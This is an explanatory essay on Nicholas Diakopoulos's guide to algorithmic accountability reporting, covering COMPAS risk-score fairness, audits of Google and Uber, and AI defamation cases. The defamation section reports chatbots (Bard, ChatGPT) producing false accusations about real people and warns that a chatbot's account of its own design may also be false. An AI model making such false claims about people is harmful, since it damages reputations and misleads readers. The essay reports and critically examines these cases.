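# Nicholas Diakopoulos's "The Algorithms Beat": a guide to reporting on algorithms

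## What is "The Algorithms Beat", and which ideas does it build on?

*The Algorithms Beat*, by Nicholas Diakopoulos, is a short guide for journalists who want to investigate algorithms. An algorithm is a sequence of steps for solving a problem. The guide is about algorithms that run on computers and rank, classify, link or filter people and information, often on a large scale. Examples include software that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending or screens videos for children. A beat is a subject that a reporter covers continuously, such as courts or health. Diakopoulos, who directs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, argues that algorithms deserve their own beat because companies and governments exercise power through them. He calls this work algorithmic accountability reporting, which applies the press's traditional watchdog role to that power.

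"The Algorithms Beat" is chapter 31 of *The Data Journalism Handbook*, edited by Liliana Bounegru and Jonathan Gray and printed by Amsterdam University Press in 2021. The book has 54 chapters and more than 70 contributors, and it follows a 2012 handbook on how journalists can use data to improve the news. By the second book, the editors thought that nobody could take data for granted any more, citing Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance and the quarrels over election forecasting after 2016. Their subtitle, *Towards a Critical Data Practice*, adapts a phrase of Philip Agre's, who wanted technical people to combine the craft of design with critique of it. Bounegru and Gray therefore asked researchers to consider the practical use of their work, and gave practitioners room to reflect on theirs. Diakopoulos is both an academic and a practitioner, having carried out several of the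 investigations he cites.

The European Journalism Centre, which produced the book with the Google News Initiative, released a working draft of the chapter on 20 April 2018, shortly after a workshop at the journalism festival in Perugia. The editors thank staff at both organisations for leaving them editorially independent, which is slightly relevant here because some of the chapter's examples involve Google's search engine. An online "beta" edition of the book came before the printed one. Klomp (2018), in *Exclusive sneak preview into the new Data Journalism Handbook*, quoted Diakopoulos as hoping to make data journalists aware of a new beat, and the draft's summary promised help for the "fledgling data journalist". Later, in a reader Q&A about the chapter, *How to watchdog algorithms*, he said that reporters without data skills could take part too, for instance by finding out who owns an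 algorithm and how an agency came to buy it. Asked how this differs from watching powerful people, he answered that the wrongs are much the same, but that the software is harder to explain, is held inside organisations where records requests often can't reach it, and may change from one day to the next.

### The framework of 2013

Most of the chapter's ideas are much older than the book. Diakopoulos traces the term "algorithmic accountability" to his own Slate article, *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013), where it appears only in a subheading. For that article, he collected the suggestions that Google and Bing offered for 110 sexual words and compared them with what the companies said they blocked. He also entered 348 violent verbs to test Google's rule against suggestions that promote violence. Bing offered no completions for "homosexual", while suggestions that clearly broke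 the companies' own rules got through. Two months later, he named the journalistic practice in an essay for The Atlantic, which the blog mathbabe reposted as *Rage against the algorithms* (2013).

In that essay, he also conceded a weakness that the field still has. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that searches for names associated with Black people more often brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest". She could not tell from her data whether the cause was Google, the advertiser or existing prejudice in society. Diakopoulos wrote that answering that question requires ordinary reporting on motives.

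Other people took up the term quickly. By March 2014, Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd had written a workshop primer titled *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), which describes journalism as one additional check on powerful institutions.

Diakopoulos sets out the full framework in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013), a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which he signed in December 2013 and the centre published in 2014. His 2015 journal version, *Algorithmic Accountability*, makes the same argument and presents five case studies of reporters at work. He argues that the power of algorithms lies in the decisions software makes, either on its own or for a person to approve. Even when an official makes the final decision, the software has already influenced what the official pays attention to. Diakopoulos then sorts these decisions into four basic types.

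Prioritization puts some things ahead of others. For example, from 2007 New York City's education department ranked about 15 percent of its teachers with a "value-added model", a statistic meant to separate a teacher's contribution from the pupils' earlier performance. News organisations obtained the scores through a freedom of information request, a legal demand for records held by a public body. The same teacher's scores across different classes or pupils correlated at only 24 percent, which suggests the measure was very noisy. Because the department had not disclosed its ranking criteria, outsiders could not easily tell why the scores were so inconsistent.

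Classification places a case in a category. YouTube's Content ID, for example, scans uploaded videos for copyrighted music and marks some as infringing. A false positive flags a video that does not infringe, such as one that qualifies as fair use, while a false negative misses one that does. Adjusting the system to reduce one kind of error often increases the other, so the setting favours either the owners of the music or the people who upload videos. Diakopoulos treats this choice as a value judgment that a reporter can ask the company to defend.

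Association marks a relationship between two things. Diakopoulos's example is an IBM marketing paper for InfoSphere Identity Insight, software that social service agencies use to detect fraud and allocate resources. In the paper's scenario, a man applies to become a foster parent, the software links him to his brother, a convicted felon, through a shared address and telephone number, and IBM advises turning him down. One may object to the agency's use of the link even though nothing in the story suggests that it is false.

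Finally, filtering includes some information and leaves out the rest. The Chinese social network Weibo had computers scan posts before publication and remove objectionable ones, while a human censor reviewed the doubtful cases.

Real systems make several of these decisions in sequence, as when YouTube classifies a video as infringing and then removes it. The scheme also covers beneficial uses of software. Diakopoulos reports that after New York's building inspectors began ranking buildings by likely fire-code violations, the share of inspections that led to eviction orders from unsafe dwellings rose from 13 to 70 percent.

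The chapter reduces all this to a single sentence, which adds "calculation" as a fifth kind of decision and replaces "prioritization" with "ranking". It leaves out the report's useful questions about each kind of decision, which a reporter could ask in an interview, such as what criteria produce the ranking, which type of error the designers chose to tolerate, and how similar two records must be before the software links them.

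The 2013 report argues at length that making owners disclose how their systems work will not be enough to remedy hidden power. In the web edition, the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), Diakopoulos gives three reasons. First, companies guard trade secrets, and an exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies refuse requests that would expose the secrets of outside software suppliers. Second, disclosure can lead people to game the system. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Third, algorithms take effort to understand. An agency can open up its data by posting a spreadsheet with a note on what the columns mean, but an account of an algorithm takes a great deal of labour to write and more to read.

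These reasons do not support journalism equally well. Trade secrets are the easiest case, because a reporter can test a system from outside without the owner's permission to see the code, though the law may still restrict such testing. Gaming is harder, because a journalist who publishes how a search engine ranks pages also informs the spammers from whom the company was trying to keep that knowledge. Diakopoulos admits this, and can only advise reporters to weigh the public benefit against the likely harm. Journalists have their best claim where information takes effort to understand, since they already explain difficult documents. He compares them to business reporters who interpret company accounts. That comparison only works if there are disclosures to interpret, so the report keeps a place for transparency, and he sketches what a disclosure policy might cover, from ranking criteria and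 input data to error rates.

### Whether algorithms make a beat

When Diakopoulos wrote in 2013 of an investigative "beat" on algorithms, he put the word in quotation marks. Chase Davis, an assistant editor at The New York Times who also taught at the Missouri School of Journalism, told Diakopoulos in an interview about whether anyone could teach the subject yet that "a beat would be a stretch because there's no single unifying theme". Jeremy Singer-Vine of The Wall Street Journal, who had investigated online pricing, similarly described the method as mostly trial and error.

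The objection is serious. A courts reporter has a building, a calendar of hearings and lawyers who return calls, and what the reporter learns from one trial helps with the next. Algorithms, by contrast, are used in many unrelated fields. One slide in the talk *Algorithms, Journalism & Democracy* (McBride and Diakopoulos, 2014) lists predictive policing, credit scores, tax audits, dating, college rankings, Airbnb prices and urban planning, among much else. Some statistics would apply to both dating sites and tax audits, but it is not clear what else a reporter who had mastered the first would know about the second.

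Diakopoulos does not mention Davis in the chapter, but he effectively replies by defining the beat around what makes an algorithm news. Algorithms typically produce decisions, which computers make very fast and for very many people. An algorithm often becomes newsworthy when one of those decisions is "bad", meaning that the system did something it was not supposed to do or failed to do something it was supposed to do. How much the story matters then depends on the harm to individuals or society. The theme that Davis could not find is thus a kind of failure with public consequences, wherever it occurs. Diakopoulos had already advised reporters in 2013 to look for an algorithm that breaks an expectation when picking a target. In the chapter, he makes that idea the basis of the whole beat.

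This answers about half of Davis's complaint. It gives an editor a reason to group a story about a risk score with one about a children's video app, and it gives reporters a question to ask in both. It doesn't address the other half, that the work crosses so many boundaries. Somebody still has to know how bail hearings run, and somebody else how insurers set rates. Diakopoulos in effect concedes this at the end of the chapter, where he recommends teams that pair specialists in method with people who know the field. Such a team looks more like a shared newsroom service than a beat assigned to one reporter. It is also unclear what "supposed to" means. As far as the report shows, YouTube had published no standard for how many fair-use videos Content ID might wrongly flag, and without one the word "bad" reflects only the reporter's own expectation.

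### From the draft to the printed text

Diakopoulos revised the chapter between April 2018 and its publication in the printed book. In the draft that Klomp released, he identifies "four different driving forces" behind stories about algorithms: discrimination, errors, breaches of law or social norms, and misuse by people. In print, he writes that there are "at least four" and that they "appear to underlie many" stories, and he bases them on watching the beat develop as well as on his own investigations. He also changes the claim that a bad decision makes an algorithm newsworthy to say that it "oftentimes" does. He was right to hedge, since he had never shown that the list was complete, and the new wording leaves room for stories about software that works exactly as its owners intended. But the changes somewhat weaken his case against Davis, because a theme that covers many of the stories,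 under four or perhaps more headings, unifies the beat less firmly.

The definition of an algorithm changed more between the draft and the published version. In the draft, Diakopoulos defines an algorithm as an ordered set of steps and discusses people mainly under the heading of misuse, the only place where he mentions "sociotechnical systems". In the published version he includes people from the start. He defines algorithms in practice as technology woven together with the people who design, operate, own and maintain it, and adds that those people are ultimately responsible for the system's decisions. This is partly a return to his 2013 report, in which he told investigators to treat algorithms as human creations and to ask about intent. The broader definition makes better sense of the phrase "algorithmic accountability", because a county official or a product manager can be held to account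 but a sequence of steps cannot. It also gives reporters who cannot read code a way to cover algorithms. But it makes the beat harder to delimit: if the beat includes everyone who runs or uses such a system, it is hard to say which large institution falls outside it.

A new paragraph in the printed text places journalism beside the political, legal, academic, activist and artistic forums in which people hold algorithms to account. Reporters contribute by mobilising public pressure, while others write regulations, set legal standards or build institutions for auditing. In 2013 Diakopoulos had offered journalists as a check on algorithmic power until legislation took shape. The printed chapter gives them a smaller but lasting role that they can realistically fill. A newspaper can publish evidence that a county's risk score is unfair, but it cannot order the county to stop using it. On the chapter's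 account, the reporters have done their share once they publish that evidence, even if a court or legislature has to do the rest.

The last substantive change adds code inspection to the technical methods. The draft Klomp published covered audits, in which a reporter varies or samples a system's inputs and records its outputs, and a looser poking and prodding. Diakopoulos cites a March 2018 story in The Verge about an algorithm that cut people's health care, and writes that a code review may be needed to check whether a program correctly implements the policy behind it. Tests from outside can show that benefits fell for certain patients, but they may not show whether the legislature wanted that result or a programmer made a mistake, which the reporter needs to know to decide whom to call.

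## When does an algorithm become a news story?

Diakopoulos's four angles (discrimination, errors, broken laws or norms, and human misuse) grew out of the five types of story he described in his 2014 talk with McBride, one of which was censorship. The printed chapter has no heading for censorship and treats filters mostly as software that makes mistakes. That treatment fits YouTube better than Weibo. If Weibo's filter removes exactly the posts its owners want removed, it makes no error, and if the state requires the removals, the company breaks no local law. A reporter could still call this a breach of a social norm, such as free expression, but would have to say whose norm it is.

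The angles also overlap. COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to criminal justice agencies, is both the chapter's main example of discrimination and its example of misuse. That makes it the best case for testing the scheme.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire and a criminal record. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large county that used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial and the state has strong open-records laws, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to their May 2016 story. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It first asked for $11,000 but lowered the price to $1,000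 after a lawyer got involved, as ProPublica's data editor recalled in the Data Stories podcast episode *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson*.

The reporters limited their analysis to the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and looked for new offences that had led to a jail booking. The scores and court files had no identifying number in common, so the reporters matched them by name and birth date. In a sample of 400 cases, the error rate was just under 4 percent.

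For the comparison that made the story famous, ProPublica treated every score above low as a prediction of reoffending and checked it for 7,214 people over two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend but had scored medium or high, was 44.85 percent for Black defendants and 23.45 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate, meaning the share of reoffenders who had scored low, was higher for white defendants, at 47.72 percent compared with 27.99 percent for Black defendants. After adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, ProPublica still found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

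Northpointe responded with a paper of about 36 pages. According to Larson's summary on Data Stories, the company argued that the score is equally predictive for both races, and ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Within each group, the score also ranked pairs of defendants in the right order of risk about 62 percent of the time.

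### Why both sets of figures can be right

Four quantities describe how such a score performs in a group of people. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of the people flagged as higher risk who reoffend. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

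The first factor is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. Multiplying it by the last factor, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, gives the number of correct flags per non-reoffender. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags per correct flag, so multiplying by it gives the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

In ProPublica's data, 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants reoffended, a base rate of 51.4 percent, compared with 966 of 2,454 white defendants, or 39.4 percent. The three factors are then about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72 for Black defendants, which multiply to 0.45, and about 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52 for white defendants, which multiply to 0.23.

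If Northpointe had made the predictive values and false negative rates identical for both races, the first factor would still have differed, and Black defendants would still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. Downey explains in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a test that makes errors cannot have the same predictive values and the same error rates for groups with different base rates. But the base rates did not dictate the gap in Broward, where the ratio was 1.9. Much of the difference came from the last factor, since COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black reoffenders and only 52 percent of the white ones. Northpointe could have narrowed that gap by using different cut-off scores for each race, but then the same score would have led to different treatment.

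Diakopoulos dismisses the company's defence in one sentence, writing that its definition of fairness ignored "the disproportionate volume of mistakes that affected Black people". He is right that a company can meet its own definition while wrongly flagging Black defendants at nearly twice the white rate. But the volume of mistakes was not very different, since COMPAS misjudged 36 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white ones when both kinds of error are counted. The difference was in the direction of the mistakes, as Larson himself said on Data Stories. Diakopoulos's sentence also makes a choice between two kinds of fairness look like an oversight.

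Larson defended his choice by arguing that the law presumes innocence, so a false positive matters more in criminal justice than elsewhere. When one of his hosts objected that the public does not want courts to release dangerous people, Larson agreed that this error harms society too. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whom Downey quotes from The Washington Post, hold that a score of seven should mean the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. A judge deciding a single case has good reason to want that, but it doesn't address the complaint of a defendant who is in jail because of the score and would have stayed out of trouble. Diakopoulos adds that such stories depend on the definition of fairness, which may reflect political assumptions. That is better advice than his verdict, and it applies to ProPublica as much as to Northpointe.

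Both sides also relied on arrests and charges, which are not the same as crimes. Larson mentioned a history of over-policing in Black neighbourhoods. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and the nearly equal predictive values are a weaker defence.

### The error in ProPublica's data

Many researchers reused ProPublica's published data without noticing a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates people received their scores. The criminal records ran to about 1 April 2016, so anyone the county scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. It had written that it removed everyone with less than two years of information, and in its *Technical Response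 to Northpointe* it gave a similar assurance about its regression. Without the 998, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

| | Black defendants, ProPublica | Black defendants, Barenstein | White defendants, ProPublica | White defendants, Barenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
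| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The correction does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those people correctly. Its finding about race therefore still holds. The correction does lower the predictive values, so that nearly half of the people with a medium or high score did not reoffend. The gap between the races in predictive value also grows from about four points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's defence as well.

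### Which errors deserve a story

The second angle is errors, which reporters can identify without comparing groups. Diakopoulos's example is YouTube Kids, an app that Google markets as safe for children and that relies on software to filter out unsuitable videos. He cites Maheshwari's November 2017 report in The New York Times that startling videos were getting past the filters.

Every such filter blocks some harmless videos and lets some unsuitable ones through, so a reporter needs a way to pick out the mistakes that matter. Diakopoulos proposes looking at how an error changes someone's treatment. An error is generally news if it brings someone more negative treatment, as when a child sees a violent video, or denies them an opportunity, as when a qualified buyer never gets a special offer. It is also news if it spares someone warranted scrutiny, as when a dangerous defendant gets a low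 risk score, because other people then bear the risk. An error can also give someone an undeserved benefit. Diakopoulos writes that a person who gets free ice cream by mistake won't complain, though others may call it unfair.

He passes over those others too quickly, because a ranking that gives one seller an undeserved benefit takes an opportunity from another. Larson described such a case on Data Stories. Amazon said it ordered offers by price plus shipping, but ProPublica found that it put its own offers and those of associated sellers at the top. This was a good story even though the favoured sellers had no reason to complain. Amazon had decided to circumvent its own ranking to make more money, so the story wasn't about an error either.

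The rule covers almost everything in the COMPAS case. ProPublica's table contains 1,282 false positives, which could mean more negative treatment, and 1,216 false negatives, which could mean missing scrutiny. The rule gives no way to weigh one kind of error against the other, which was the subject of the COMPAS dispute, or to decide how many errors make a story. Google's promise of safety helps with the second question for YouTube Kids, because parents who believe it expect almost no violent videos, but nobody expects a crime forecast to be right every time.

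Another difficulty is that a score alone does not determine how a defendant is treated. Larson said that the Broward judge considered the scores but could not say exactly how he used them. ProPublica had shown which defendants the software scored wrongly. To show that these errors led to harm under Diakopoulos's rule, a reporter would also need to know whom the judge would have released without the score.

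### Software that breaks a law or a norm

The third angle concerns software that breaks rules, rather than regulators who fail to enforce them. Facebook's "People You May Know" feature, which suggests possible friends, shows why Diakopoulos needs a separate angle for this. Hill reported in Gizmodo that the feature had revealed a sex worker's real identity to her clients, and Gizmodo later built a tool for tracking the suggestions. Facebook had made no factual error, since these people did know each other, and the match was harmful because it was accurate. Diakopoulos explains such cases by the fact that software uses only what somebody has measured, so it misses much of the social context. A record of who knows whom, for example, may not show that one of them wants to keep it secret.

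His legal example is defamation by autocomplete, where a search engine suggests a word such as "fraud" after a person's name. The definition he uses requires "a false statement of fact" that damages someone's reputation or business. A suggested search fits that definition awkwardly because the reader has to infer the accusation. A chatbot can write out the whole accusation, so defamation ought to be a better angle for stories about chatbots.

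A current case partly supports this. In October 2025 Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google over Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, wrongly linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for his execution. Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She wrote of a new frontier for defamation law, but decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the new questions for later.

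One of those questions is what Google intended. American public figures who sue for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's unusual theory that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but declined, before the parties had exchanged any evidence, to rule out that the software can review its own programming. A reporter should be more skeptical, because a chatbot that can produce a false account of a man's crimes can also produce a false account of its own design. Its answer is at most a lead to check with engineers and documents.

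A false output may not be enough to win a defamation case. ChatGPT, summarising a lawsuit for a journalist, wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the summary, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The law firm Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) adds that the judge considered what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have concluded. A German court, however, has held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that ruling and Google's challenge to it.

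So the angle helps reporters find stories but is less useful for deciding how to word them. The Walters summary was false and potentially harmful, so it was newsworthy as an error regardless of what the judge decided. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "defamed" someone makes a legal claim that may fail, when "made a false accusation" would be enough.

### Did Broward County misuse the score?

The fourth angle is misuse, in which people ignore the designers' guidelines for a system. Diakopoulos writes that Northpointe had calibrated one version of its tool for men and another for women, and that Broward County misused the men's version by scoring women on it. He cites the Data Stories podcast with Larson, but Larson's claim there is narrower. Larson says that a high-risk woman has the same risk as a medium-risk man, that the company sells an add-on to correct this, and that the county didn't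 buy it. ProPublica similarly mentions a custom test for women that Broward did not use, but neither source describes the county's version as calibrated for men.

Other documents point to a single scale for both sexes. Florida State University researchers who examined the county's system in 2010 noted in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* that a separate package for women existed and that Broward's version did "not include unique calibrations for males or females". The company's later *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (equivant, 2019) describes a core product designed for both.

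In its field guide, Northpointe (2011) explains that a score is a rank within a reference population, which it calls a norm group. The company offered four male and four female norm groups, compared women with other women by default, and let each agency choose which group to use. None of these documents makes clear which group Broward used in 2013 and 2014.

The reoffending rates can't show whether the software was misused. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Judges needed to know this, because the same score meant a different likelihood of reoffending for women than for men. But if the software ranks women against other women, a woman can get a nine because she is riskier than most women and still be less likely to reoffend than a man with a nine. The default setting could therefore have produced the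 same pattern as the alleged misuse.

Downey reran the analysis by sex and found almost equal false positive rates, 32.1 percent for women and 32.4 percent for men, and similar false negative rates. But the predictive values were 51 percent for women and 64 percent for men. COMPAS is therefore fair to women by the test that ProPublica applied to race, but unfair by the test that Northpointe's defenders preferred. Anyone who condemns the score as unfair by both race and sex, as the chapter in effect does, is using two different definitions of fairness. Downey also calculated that equalising the predictive values would mean raising the threshold for women to about 6.8 and lowering the one for men to 3.4. The score would then miss 74 percent of the women who reoffend and 31 percent of the men.

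A reporter looking for misuse in Broward had a better lead in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. The Florida State researchers found no published evidence that COMPAS could predict new arrests or missed hearings among people awaiting trial. The county had been using it since May 2008, and the judge at first hearings had been receiving the scores since March 2009. The county commissioned the study to fill that gap, which counts in its favour. Whether it was negligent to use the scores without such evidence depends on what Northpointe had told the county about pretrial use, and the first records to request would be the contract and training materials.

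## How does the chapter tell reporters to investigate an algorithm?

Asking Broward County for its contract and training materials would be ordinary reporting, which Diakopoulos considers as important as ever. A reporter can file records requests, interview insiders such as designers and data scientists, and look for people the system has affected. The chapter's technical methods include code inspection and reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. Reporters can also audit a system using data collected automatically or from volunteers, or simply prod it and see how it reacts. The choice of method depends on the story's angle and on how much access the reporter has to the algorithm, its data and its code.

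Prodding an algorithm and describing how it reacts is the method that needs the least access. In *How to watchdog algorithms*, Diakopoulos praises Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed, who used it to illustrate a change to Facebook's News Feed. Such a story can show readers a problem, but not how common it is.

Code inspection needs the most access, and companies seldom grant it. One exception was Azavea, the maker of HunchLab, which predicts where crimes are likely. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating the algorithms that govern our lives* (2016), Azavea shared its methodology and models with reporters from The Marshall Project, a newsroom that covers criminal justice. One of them, Maurice Chammah, said this let the reporters discuss the issues of predictive policing instead of the company's secrecy. For example, HunchLab maps violent crimes but not drug crimes, an area known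 for racial disparities.

### How an audit works

Auditing is the only method the chapter explains at any length. Researchers had long used audits to study bias in housing markets, typically by sending landlords applicants who differed only in race. Diakopoulos describes algorithm audits in a few sentences, but the cases in his Tow Center report show what each step involves.

The reporter first has to define what the system should do. The company may have stated a rule, as Google did when it promised to keep pornography out of its search suggestions. Otherwise the reporter can base the definition on a law, a social norm, a rival product or statistics.

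The next step is to choose the inputs. When The Wall Street Journal investigated whether online shops charged people different prices, its reporters loaded the shops' pages through proxy servers, which make a visit appear to come from another location. They also built browsing profiles for imaginary shoppers. They could not rent proxies in every area, so their sample differed from the one they wanted.

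The reporter then collects the outputs, which should match what users see. Michael Keller of The Daily Beast wanted to know which words, such as "abortion", an iPhone would not correct when misspelled. He first tested a large dictionary through an API, a channel that lets one program query another. But an actual phone corrected some of the words the API did not, so he wrote scripts that typed each word into a simulated iPhone. In his own study of search suggestions, Diakopoulos ignored any that the API returned but the search page never displayed.

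Finally, the reporter compares the outputs and looks for errors that form a pattern. The Journal first picked out shops whose prices varied by location in a way that did not look random, then wrote separate code to examine each shop. At Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pricing pattern. Such patterns can be hard to see because a shop may be running its own price experiments, which look like noise from outside. If a system changes quickly, the reporter may have to send all the inputs at the same time.

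This procedure works best when a reporter can see both the inputs and the outputs, as with search suggestions. The reporter can then change one input, hold the others steady and see how the output changes. Diakopoulos says data journalists most often see only the outputs, as with New York's teacher scores, and have to guess at the inputs from correlations.

In its Message Machine project, ProPublica drew a wrong conclusion about how Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign targeted its emails. The campaign sent different people slightly different versions of the same email. ProPublica collected thousands of these emails from recipients and asked them about their demographics, where they lived, and whether they had donated or volunteered, using their answers as a substitute for the campaign's hidden data. In one instance, ProPublica reported that the campaign was targeting people by age,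 but learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age.

### What counts as normal

Diakopoulos writes that the definition of "unbiased" sometimes comes from a "data-driven baseline", and he cites his group's audits of Google during the 2016 US elections. In the Q&A he gives one result: CNN and The New York Times received 44 percent of the impressions (appearances of a link in the search results) in Google's "top stories". To judge whether that share is high, a reader needs a neutral baseline, such as the two outlets' share of all the articles published on the same subjects.

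In Slate (2016), members of his lab described a study of Google's guide to the candidates' positions. The study used a simpler expectation, and one of their complaints was that Google gave the candidates unequal space. Equal space is easy to check and many readers would accept it as fair, but it is a less convincing standard if one candidate has said much more about policy than the other.

A later audit, *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019), has a proper data-driven baseline. In November 2017, Trielli and Diakopoulos ran 188 searches about hard news, repeating each one every minute for 24 hours. They used a browser with no history and no login to limit personalization, and collected 6,302 links. They sorted news sources as left- or right-leaning by the politics of the Facebook users who shared them. Diakopoulos reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit suggests Google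 favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) that left-leaning sources received 62.4 percent of the impressions and right-leaning ones 11.3 percent.

That ratio of more than five to one looks less damning when compared with what news organisations had published than with an even split. When the researchers ran the same searches in GDELT, a database of news articles, they found 2.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. The comparable ratio in Google's results was 3.2, which is presumably lower than the earlier figure because it counts each article once, however often it appeared. Much of the imbalance therefore already existed in the published coverage, and Google's selection increased it. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a slight exaggeration, although the ratio rose by almost half.

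GDELT is not neutral either, because a count of articles gives no weight to their quality. A reporter without such a database can run the same searches on a second search engine, as Roth and anderson suggest in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *How to conduct a DIY algorithm audit* (2024). The comparison would show that the two companies select news differently, but not which selects it better.

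### Uber's waiting times in Washington

The chapter's example of an audit for discrimination is a study of Uber by Diakopoulos and Jennifer Stark, published in The Washington Post as *Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people* (2016). The study began with surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares where demand is high, rather than with race. Diakopoulos had earlier found that surge pricing seemed to move drivers around the city without putting more of them on the road. If so, some neighbourhoods would lose cars, and he and Stark wanted to know which.

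They chose 276 addresses, with at least one in every census tract in the District of Columbia. For four weeks from 3 February 2016, their program queried Uber's API every three minutes for the expected wait and surge price at each address. They averaged the results for uberX, the most common service, by tract. Then they tested whether a tract's racial makeup predicted its wait times after allowing for household income and poverty.

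Stark recalls in OpenNews' *How I Investigated Uber Surge Pricing in D.C.* that an Uber engineer asked, during the call for comment, whether she and Diakopoulos had accounted for population density. They had not, so she reran the model while Diakopoulos kept the company on the line. She still found that tracts with more people of colour had longer expected waits, especially where poverty was also high.

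A reader of their published code later found a bug in the program that gathered the data. Stark and Diakopoulos fixed it in October 2016 and collected new data. *Correction to "Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people"* (2016) lists the changes.

| | Original story | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the worst-served areas named | almost 7 minutes | over 6.5 minutes |
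| Average wait in Dupont Circle, Logan Circle and Georgetown | just over 4 minutes | just over 3 minutes |
| Share of the time those three areas had surge prices | 43% | 27% |
| Range of that share across all tracts | 16% to 47% | 2% to 32% |

The surge figures changed a great deal, but the main finding held and became more statistically significant. In the new model, which put all four variables on a common scale, race had a larger coefficient (0.53) than density (−0.29), income (−0.19) or poverty (−0.16). The correction is a good argument for publishing code, since the reporters had not caught the mistake themselves. The study is still limited because it used wait times predicted by Uber, and nobody timed the actual waits.

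The finding may not hold elsewhere. A University of Washington (2016) study of nearly a million observations around Seattle found that poorer neighbourhoods had shorter waits for uberX after adjusting for density. In Washington, DC, the estimated relationship with income was the opposite. As Stark had argued, a different result in another city does not make the DC finding less true. But if Uber's service favours richer areas in one city and poorer areas in another, local conditions probably explain much of the pattern.

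### Collecting results from volunteers

A reporter auditing a personalized system from one computer sees only one version of it, so the chapter suggests recruiting volunteers. Its main example is a project by the German group AlgorithmWatch before the federal election of September 2017. Six state media authorities commissioned the research, and Spiegel Online was its media partner (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018, *What did you see?*). The researchers were testing the "filter bubble" theory, that personalized software shows people mainly what fits their existing views.

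Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google for 16 terms (the names of the main parties and their leading politicians) at fixed times of day and sent the first page of results to the researchers. Diakopoulos says it collected almost 6 million results from more than 4,000 users.

The results suggested that any filter bubble was small. In searches for prominent politicians, users shared on average seven or eight of about nine ordinary results, according to the interim report by Krafft, Gamer and colleagues, *Filterblase geplatzt?* ("Has the filter bubble burst?"). Searches for parties varied more, with up to about four results differing. The differences shrank when the researchers compared only users in Germany, and again when they compared only users in Berlin, so much of the variation seems to have come from location. Personalization by Google could therefore explain at most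 the one or two results that differed in searches for politicians.

The sample was weaker than the chapter's totals suggest. The volunteers were self-selected, and only about 507 contributed results on an average day. An early version of the Firefox plug-in gave every user the same identification number, so the researchers discarded about a third of the links. They also tested only searches for names, and a voter who searches for a rumour about a politician might see something quite different.

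Facebook's "People You May Know" was harder to study because Facebook hid some of its inputs. The company told Gizmodo that the feature used mutual friends, uploaded contacts, shared networks and many other kinds of information that it would not specify. Gizmodo's reporters therefore built a tool that recorded a user's suggested friends every six hours and kept the records on the user's computer. They asked people to get in touch if they saw something they could not explain.

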